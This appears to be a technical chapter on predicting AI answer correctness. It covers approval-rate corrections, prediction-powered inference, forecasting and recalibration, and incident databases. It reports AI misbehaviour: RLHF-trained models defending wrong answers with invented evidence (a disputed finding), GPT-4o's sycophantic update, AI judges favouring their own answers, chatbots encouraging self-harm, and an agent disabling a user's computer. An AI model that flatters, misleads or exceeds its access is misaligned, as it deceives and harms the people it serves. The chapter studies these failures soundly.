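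In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If mistakes were independent, an answer with five claims would have all five right only about half the time (0.87⁵ = 0.50). Mistakes probably cluster, so the share of flawless answers is likely higher. AI search agents calibrated on a set of verified annotations checked the claims, so the labels also contain errors. Accuracy alone would be a poor target, since an answer that makes no claims can't contain a false one. Arena's combined ranking gives accuracy a default weight of 25% and human votes the other 75%.

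#### Training on approval

Training a system on feedback may widen the gap between approval and correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that another model predicts they will rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after such training. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two options was right.

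Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the answers before training and 70.2% after. The researchers found that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

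These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. A builder should measure the rate of false approval again after every round of training rather than take 70% as typical.

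A failure at OpenAI supports that advice. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards for the update. In its early assessment, the company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

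Tests before the release hadn't revealed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A predictor trained to estimate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have given the update a good forecast too, and might even have predicted the ratings accurately. A builder who cares about users' welfare therefore needs a later outcome, such as whether people still think the advice was good after a week.

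### Correcting approval with expert grades

A small expert-graded sample can correct an approval rate. Say that users approve 80% of a system's answers. Experts grade a random sample of 200 of these rated answers and find 140 correct and 60 wrong. Users had approved 133 of the correct answers (95%) and 24 of the wrong ones (40%). If r is the true share of correct answers, then

approval rate = 0.95r + 0.40(1 − r)

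because approvals come partly from correct answers and partly from wrong ones. Solving for r gives

true rate = (approval rate − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate)

= (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.727

So about 73% of the answers are correct, not 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and applies it to language models that mark other models' answers. The same algebra applies when the imperfect judge is a user.

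The result is uncertain because the 40% comes from only 60 wrong answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 52%, and those two values would give true rates of 78% and 65%. The uncertainty grows as the two approval rates get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them. An error of 2 points in the overall approval rate shifts the result by 3.6 points when the difference is 0.55, and by 10 points when it is 0.20.

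#### When the correction fails

The correction also assumes that the approval rates from the graded sample apply wherever the builder uses them. A second system might also have 80% approval but give more persuasive answers, so that users approve 65% of its wrong ones. Its true rate of correct answers would be (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65), or 50%. A builder who reused the 40% from the first system would estimate 73% for both and miss the 23-point difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that, with AI judges, sharing error rates between systems can severely bias a comparison.

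Changes in topic cause the same problem. Users notice when a program crashes but may not notice when a chatbot misquotes a law. If the share of legal questions rises, users approve a larger share of wrong answers, and a correction based on last month's rates overestimates how often the system succeeds. The builder can fix this by grading a separate sample for each system and each major topic. A corrected result below 0% or above 100% may mean the builder is using the wrong rates.

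Even a perfect correction recovers the true rate only among answers that users rated. To learn about the rest, experts have to grade some unrated answers.

#### Training a predictor on corrected approval

A predictor for single requests can use the same equation during training. The predictor outputs p, the chance that the answer is correct. The training procedure converts p into the chance of approval, 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p), and compares that with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At p = 0.9, for example, the chance of approval is 89.5%. Training then no longer treats a thumbs-up on a hard question as proof that the answer is correct. As before, the two approval rates have to fit the kind of request.

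### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way of combining a few expensive labels with many cheap ones. It starts with the average of the cheap labels and then adds the average error that experts find in a graded sample:

estimate = average approval + average of (expert grade − approval) in the graded sample

In the example, users approved 78.5% of the 200 graded answers, and experts marked 70% of them as correct. The estimate is 80% + (70% − 78.5%), or 71.5%. This method doesn't need separate rates for correct and wrong answers, but the graded sample must be drawn at random from the same population as the other answers.

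*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula above that multiplies the cheap labels by a factor λ wherever they appear. Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert grades. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap labels are biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the expert grades alone.

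How much expert work this saves depends on how closely users' thumbs ratings track the expert grades. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of grades required falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between the two. In the example, R² is about 0.38, so 200 grades combined with the ratings give the same precision as about 320 grades alone. If users approved 95% of correct answers but also 75% of wrong ones, and the overall approval rate were still 80%, R² would be only 0.05 and the ratings would hardly be worth using.

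Any prediction of the grade can serve as the proxy label. A builder could combine the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the topic and a language model's grade, and could include unrated answers by treating "no rating" as a third response. AI judges are convenient but imperfect substitutes for people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This bias is another reason to grade a sample of each system's answers.

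The usual confidence intervals become unreliable when the graded sample is very small. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes alternatives based on repeated resampling and versions that correct separately for each group of requests. Most earlier versions of the method assume that the choice of which models to compare doesn't depend on previous results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to leaderboards that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes.

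### Consent, privacy and a complete record

The prompt is the most useful part of a feedback log and often the hardest to share. Singh and colleagues assembled data that included roughly 2 million public votes, 1.9 million of them without prompts. Votes without prompts can be used to rank models overall, but not to train a predictor for individual prompts.

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down hasn't necessarily agreed to let others read the conversation. The text may also concern someone who never used the chatbot, such as the patient in a nurse's notes. Removing names may not be enough if a person's job, town and illness together identify them. A company can keep the text private, train the predictor itself and release only the demand levels, topic, system version and rating of each request. Outsiders can learn from such data but can't check whether the answers were correct. Asking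 for consent changes the sample, since people with sensitive requests are probably more likely to refuse.

The invented record below contains the fields that the corrections require.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record and date | fb-20718, 4 May 2026 |
| System | examplelab/alpha-7b, version of 2 April 2026, temperature 0.7 |
| Request | Which city has more people, Canberra or the Gold Coast? |
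| Response | Canberra, the national capital, is the larger of the two. |
| Topic and language | Geography, English |
| Feedback offered | Thumbs up or down, after every answer |
| User's rating | Up |
| Behaviour afterwards | Copied the answer; no edit, retry or complaint |
| User | Random code that links ratings by the same person |
| Expert grade | Incorrect; the Gold Coast has more people |
| Grading conditions | One expert, no time limit, rating hidden |
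| Chance of selection for grading | 2% of all answers, rated or not |
| Permission | Research inside the company; no publication of the text |

A user can approve a wrong answer and then copy it, in which case both the rating and the behaviour wrongly suggest that the answer was correct. An expert who grades the answer shouldn't see the user's rating first, because it might influence the grade. If experts grade a larger share of the answers on some topics than on others, the record should include each answer's chance of selection. An answer with a 2% chance represents 50 answers, while one with a 10% chance represents 10. For a pairwise vote, the record should also include the second system and its answer, the position of each answer on the screen, and all the options the voter had, including "both bad".

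## Using people's and models' forecasts

A forecast is an estimate of an outcome's probability made before anyone knows the result, while a rating is a judgment of an existing answer. Suppose a nurse estimates an 80% chance that a chatbot gets a dose right. If she makes the estimate before asking, she bases it on what she knows about the chatbot and the question. After she reads the reply, her estimate also depends on how convincing the reply is, and is subject to the errors people make when they judge finished answers. A predictor that runs before the subject system can use only her earlier estimate.

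A reasoning model asked for its chance of solving a short problem may first solve the problem in its hidden reasoning, and then report its confidence in the finished answer rather than a forecast made before trying. Barkan therefore set the models' reasoning budget to zero when collecting forecasts on short tasks.

### Carlini's GPT-4 challenge

In Carlini's online game from August 2023, players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer each of 28 questions correctly. The game is aimed at people who talk confidently about what language models can and can't do. The first question is about the capital of France, and later ones include integration by parts, the best move in a chess position, a restaurant bill, Wordle and a drawing of the US flag.

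The results page sorts the tasks into those that GPT-4 could solve and those it couldn't, so every question has a single yes-or-no outcome. For a task like drawing a flag, that outcome depends partly on how good a drawing the grader required.

Under log-loss, a player who gives GPT-4 a 90% chance of success loses −ln(0.9) = 0.11 if it succeeds and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if it fails. The largest loss on two players' results pages is 6.908, the penalty for giving the actual outcome a 0.1% probability, so the game seems to cap the penalty there. At the end, players learn whether they were over- or underconfident, how their calibration compares with everyone else's, and how much higher they would have ranked with the same answers but better calibration.

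The same pages give other players' average loss on each question. On Carlini's page for one player, these averages have a mean of 1.40, about twice the 0.69 that anyone can get by leaving every answer at 50%. Other players' average loss was below 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and integration by parts. Their worst average was 2.39, on a question called "ASCII hello", the same loss as giving a 9% chance to what happened. A second page from Carlini has almost identical averages.

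By this score, therefore, the players were on average no better than chance. But a high log-loss doesn't prove that they couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Someone who is certain about every answer and right 80% of the time has an average loss of about 1.38. The player on the first page was certain about 13 questions and right on 10 of them. The other three accounted for 60% of the player's total loss. If the player had given the favoured outcome a 77% chance on all 13, the average loss would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.74. The averages also don't show how many players did worse than 50-50, since a few very confident players can raise the mean.

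Most players presumably chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, although a class at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville did the challenge as a lab exercise. The questions are about the launch version of GPT-4, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently. The challenge is good evidence that confident people can forecast badly, but its probabilities are of little use for predicting how a 2026 system will behave.

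### Generalising from one answer

Most people form their expectations of a chatbot by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use one answer to predict another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the models. It drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks were chosen to be difficult for language models. The team collected 18,972 examples.

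In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimates. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. The data can therefore be used to study how beliefs change, but not to measure how often they do.

BERT predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether people would revise an estimate, compared with 0.60 for a baseline given only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. On random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

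Vafa and colleagues then compared the estimated beliefs with the actual results of eight models. When trusting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

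That last comparison is weak, because the gap is tiny and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. With such a lopsided weighting, the score nearly equals one minus people's average belief that the model would succeed on the questions it got wrong. That average was roughly 60% for weak and strong models alike. So the data don't establish that GPT-4's failures were harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but they give no sign that GPT-4's were easier. Some failures would have surprised anyone. For example, Llama-2 70B kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a football match and then failed on another with nearly the same wording.

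### Models that forecast their own success

Barkan had models forecast their success on each of 1,140 Python tasks and, separately, attempt the tasks. Every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting, although more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

A second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model received nine offers of work, one after another. It earned a dollar for each accepted task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. Each model could solve half of the tasks it was offered, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per offer. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 remained just as overconfident and roughly broke even.

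Over the nine offers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more by becoming choosier, but its AUC did not improve, meaning it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the poor results came mainly from the probabilities. This is encouraging for a builder, who can correct a model's stated probabilities without retraining the model.

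In a third experiment, models estimated their chance of success after every step of repairing a software issue. Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on issues they went on to solve, which raised their AUC in the early steps. They then slowly became confident on the issues they failed to solve too, and their AUC fell below its starting value. A builder who uses such forecasts on long tasks should test estimates from several points in the run instead of assuming that the latest one is the best.

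### Models that forecast experiments

A model can also forecast how a change will affect another system. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. One proposal was to train a second classifier and average its predictions with those of the first. The proposing model made each change and measured the new score. Five models then predicted that score from the task, the existing code and its score, the proposal and the changed lines of code. After leaving out failed runs and missing predictions, the team analysed 269 proposals.

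In the table, R² is the share of variation that the predictions and the results have in common, so 1 is perfect. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Average predicted change per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
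| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 units, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a builder has the prediction and wants to know the result. For Opus, the slope of predicted on actual changes is 0.61 and R² is 0.49. The two regression slopes multiply to R², so the slope of actual on predicted changes is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus predicts an improvement of 1 unit, the actual improvement averages about 0.8, so a builder would get better estimates by shrinking the predictions rather than enlarging them. Opus can underestimate large changes even though its predictions need shrinking, because a noisy forecaster misses much of what makes those changes large.

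The accuracy on direction may not carry over to real research. To get a spread of results, the team asked for ideas that would worsen the score as often as ideas that would improve it, whereas a research agent normally proposes only improvements. Accuracy also varied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so a single correction across tasks would fit some badly.

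Models did far worse in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026). Eight models gave ranges for the performance of four algorithms that look for causes and effects in data. The true average over 100 runs fell inside the range in only 15.9% of 1,664 comparisons. Ranges drawn at random would have contained it in 36.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the random ranges, with 39.4%, and that difference could be due to chance.

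The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast may also arise because forecasters in the competition study knew the current score and only had to predict a change. Giving any forecaster a measured starting point, such as the system's success rate on similar tasks, probably helps.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

A forecast of a benchmark score describes a system's performance across many tasks, so anyone building a predictor should store it separately from forecasts about single tasks. Like a scaling law, it can give a starting estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet.

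Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the best scores by the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
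| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close, but those for Cybench were 20 points too low and those for OSWorld 13 points too low. Some respondents had expected AI companies to withhold high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A forecasting question should therefore specify whether respondents are predicting what a system can do or what its developer will publish.

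The same people were worse at forecasting events outside benchmarks. They expected three AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split in an older tournament, using 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a uniform guess over the possible range, yet the average score was well below the site's usual level. Most of these questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT,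 so builders can learn little about today's forecasts from the size of the errors.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

A forecast is useful as data only if somebody stored it before the result came in, because people misremember what they expected. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, argues that AI moves so fast that it is hard to recall what seemed impossible a few years ago. Each record should contain the time, the exact system and task, the probability, and the rule for deciding the outcome. If the forecaster later revises the probability, the revision should go in a new record and the old one should stay unchanged.

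The record should also state what the forecaster knew. In the 2025 survey, the reference score for SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The organisers updated the form several weeks after opening it, so two people who both answered 85% may have been forecasting very different amounts of progress. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest for language models, separates models given the current market forecast from models that aren't. A model given the forecast could score well by copying it.

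More information doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares three sets of predictions for the same benchmarks. Forecasters on the website Hypermind had an extra month and could read its author's published predictions, yet they did notably worse on MMLU, though better on MATH. Time stamps on forecasts let a builder separate the value of late information from the forecaster's skill.

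A forecaster's average Brier score also depends on which questions they answered. *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench changed its ranking method because of this problem. Suppose Ana forecasts only tasks on which a system succeeds 95% of the time, while Ben forecasts only tasks on which it succeeds half the time. If both state the true probabilities, Ana's expected Brier score is 0.0475 and Ben's is 0.25, although neither could have done better. To compare them, the builder can score a baseline, such as the system's success rate on each type of task, on exactly the questions each person answered, and measure how far each person beats it. Ana and Ben would both tie with this baseline, and their forecasts would add nothing to the data the builder already has.

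### Recalibrating a forecaster

If a forecaster's 90% regularly comes true 70% of the time, the builder can correct it. The usual correction works on the log-odds of a probability,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The corrected probability p′ comes from

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

where a raises or lowers all the forecasts and b stretches them away from 50% or shrinks them towards it. A forecaster with b below 1 is overconfident, and one with b above 1 is underconfident.

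In the example, logit(0.90) is 2.197 and logit(0.70) is 0.847. If a = 0, then b = 0.847 / 2.197, or about 0.39. A forecast of 75% has log-odds of 1.099, and multiplying by b gives 0.424, which converts back to about 60%. A forecast of 99% becomes about 85%, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50%.

The example assumed a = 0 because one observed frequency can't determine both a and b. Suppose the builder also finds that forecasts of 50% come true only 40% of the time. Then a is −0.405, b rises to 0.57, and the 75% forecast becomes about 56%. In practice the builder fits a and b to all the past forecasts by logistic regression, which minimises log-loss. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the builder first has to move them to limits such as 1% and 99%.

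Small samples make the correction unreliable. Prieto fitted a similar line to an earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus, of which 23 had yes-or-no answers. The estimate corresponds to b = 2.07, which would turn a forecast of 75% into 91%, but the 95% interval for b runs from about 1 (no correction) to 6.9. With so few results, it is safer to start near b = 1, or with the value for similar forecasters, and adjust it as evidence accumulates. The builder should also fit the correction on older forecasts and check it on newer ones, since people and models can learn to be less confident.

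As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't improve the AUC. A Metaculus contest between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters illustrates this limit. *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* reports that the best bot and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

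### Pooling forecasts

After recalibrating each forecaster, the builder can combine their probabilities by averaging the log-odds. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the average log-odds is 0.88, which converts back to 71%. The ordinary average is 70%. The two methods give similar results unless some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

Whether the forecasters have different information matters more. Suppose three people each start at 50% and move to 70% after seeing evidence. If they all read the same leaderboard, they have only one piece of evidence, and the pooled forecast should stay at 70%. If each saw an independent test of the system, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Real groups are somewhere in between, and the builder can estimate where by applying the recalibration formula again, this time to past pooled forecasts. For three people, b should be near 1 if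 they share all their information and near 3 if they share none.

A large crowd can contain surprisingly little independent information. If every pair of n forecasters has errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces the noise as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 421 people and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), this comes to just 3.3. All the respondents in the 2025 survey saw the same starting figure for company revenue, $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. No amount of averaging can remove an error that everyone copied from the form, although Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would still have left the forecast far too low.

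Language models may share sources too, because they learn from much of the same text. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the ranges from different models lay 2.6 times further apart on newly generated data sets than on well-known ones, and took this as a sign that the models recall the same published results. The evidence is mixed, since much of the gap comes from a metric that grows with the size of the data set's network, and the paper's percentage measure of agreement was slightly higher on the new data. A builder can check for shared sources by measuring whether two models' past errors go in the same direction on the same tasks.

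Pooling also fails when the extra forecasters are weak. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a tournament about world events, where it did no better than answering 50% every time. Giving such a forecaster equal weight only dilutes the others' forecasts. For the later Metaculus contest, *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* reports a score of 29.0 for the best bot alone, 28.4 for the median of the best two and 25.1 for the best three, where higher is better. This comparison favours the single bot because the analysts picked it after seeing the results. A builder who must choose in advance can at least avoid relying entirely on the wrong forecaster by pooling.

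### When a forecast changes the outcome

People act on forecasts, which can make the data misleading. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 requests a 30% chance of success. After seeing the forecasts, staff attach the relevant manual to each request, and 60 succeed. The forecasts now look far too low, although they may have been right for the requests as first written. The builder can avoid this by storing each request as it was at the time of the forecast and treating the improved version as a new instance with its own forecast.

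If a company gives an AI system only the tasks with a forecast chance of success above 80%, it never learns whether its 40% forecasts were right. To find out, it can run a random 5% of the rejected tasks in a test environment where failure does no harm, and count each of these results 20 times when it recalibrates the forecasts.

Users' own expectations have the same effect. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues give the example of students who learn from experience which homework questions a chatbot is likely to get wrong. If they stop asking those questions, the chatbot's success rate goes up without any change in the chatbot.

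The success rate can also fall when the system improves. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. They assume the second model can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question. A builder who compares the two success rates would pick the worse model. Comparing the models on the same questions, or on questions with the same demands, avoids this mistake.

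## Using incident databases

Incident databases contain almost only failures, but they are useful for building predictors because they describe harm to real people, including kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for.

### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue modelled on the registers that aviation and cybersecurity use to learn from failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how its editors work. An incident is any alleged harm or near harm, to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played a part. Cases of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights therefore count, even if the cars hit nobody.

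The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which compiles its entries automatically. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could have.

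AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. It also collects controversies, so it includes entries that other databases might exclude, such as OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4.

The sizes of the first two databases in the table come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The information on AIAAIC and most of the fields come from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

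| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it | Software collects and sorts news articles | Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it |
| Useful fields | Developer, deployer, harmed parties | Country, type of AI task, type of harm | Developer, deployer, country, sector, technology, purpose |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) |
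| Access | Weekly copies of the whole database | Downloads of up to 100 results at a time | An online spreadsheet, with harm data for paying members only |

Adding up these sizes would count many events more than once. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and grouped duplicates across all three databases, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

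The OECD monitor needs the most cleaning. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may be recorded as a new incident. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded the monitor from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of 499 incidents, because its curation is automatic and its definition is broader.

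### From event to entry

An event has to pass several filters before it becomes a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and tell somebody. A journalist usually has to write about it, a contributor or software has to find the article, and an editor or a language model has to classify the event as an incident under the database's definition. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how these filters combine for two kinds of harm.

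| Step | Chatbot gives a wrong dose | Robotaxi hits a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 100% |
| They connect it with the AI system and report it | 40% | 90% |
| The press covers it | 20% | 50% |
| Somebody submits the article | 10% | 50% |
| An editor accepts it | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of an entry | 0.3% | 20% |

Even if robotaxi accidents and wrong doses were equally common, the database would contain about 63 accident reports for every report of a wrong dose. A model trained on it would predict very little harm from medical questions.

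Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the databases show clear signs of selection. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports. Almost all the reports were in English. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Members of the public who could not have avoided the system, such as pedestrians and voters, suffered harm in 39%, and users in 35%. These figures reflect both the real pattern of harm and journalists' interest in famous companies and surprising stories.

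The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of its importance, because it partly depends on when the contributor stops searching. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that this happened when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

A few contributors' habits can shape an incident database. Agarwal and Nene report that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. In AIAAIC, 47% of the incidents were listed under the United States alone, and 2% under India. Mengesha and colleagues describe the kind of case that is likely to be missing, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, no victim can afford to sue, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

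Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely do. In 2023, AIID's editors began tagging reports as official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

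### What an entry leaves open

The number of events an entry describes is often unclear. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. AIID has one entry for the scandal, although an editor could argue for one per family. Another entry covers an official investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla accidents.

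The number of harms can be far larger than the number of entries. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model count the separate harms in 12 AIID entries from 2025 about chatbots and self-harm. It estimated between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of them from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots. A builder should therefore store the numbers of entries, events and people harmed in separate fields.

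Some harms have no clear victim. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The harm to any one viewer is hard to establish, even if the effect on society is serious. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, may never produce an event that fits the definition of an incident.

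Annotation can add further errors. Where a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. Such labels are reasonable for a study of possible harms, but a predictor trained on them would learn from assumed harms as well as actual outcomes. One of the classification schemes used with AIID marks each technical detail as "known" or "potential", and anyone building a training set can mark every field this way, including the outcome.

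Database entries about AI agents usually lack the facts that would explain the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent that was given remote access to a user's computer and made it unusable. An investigator would want to know whether the instructions were unclear, the agent misread an error message, or it had more access than it needed. Finding out requires the activity log, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Public databases rarely have any of these, because reporting is voluntary and the information may be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

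A database may be much smaller after cleaning. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which researchers read 126 AIID entries and kept the 72 that concerned reliability. Of these, 29 (40%) involved a death or an injury. That share can't be applied to AI failures in general, because a failure that hurts nobody is much less likely to reach the news. Zheng and colleagues warn that the data can help explain what causes incidents but can't give the probability of one.

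### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance that a harm becomes an entry

Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could have happened. If the number of reported incidents doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, the system may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may be giving it twice as much attention.

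Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the number of incident reports from the amount of use and the rate of bad responses, for conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of entries grew sixfold.

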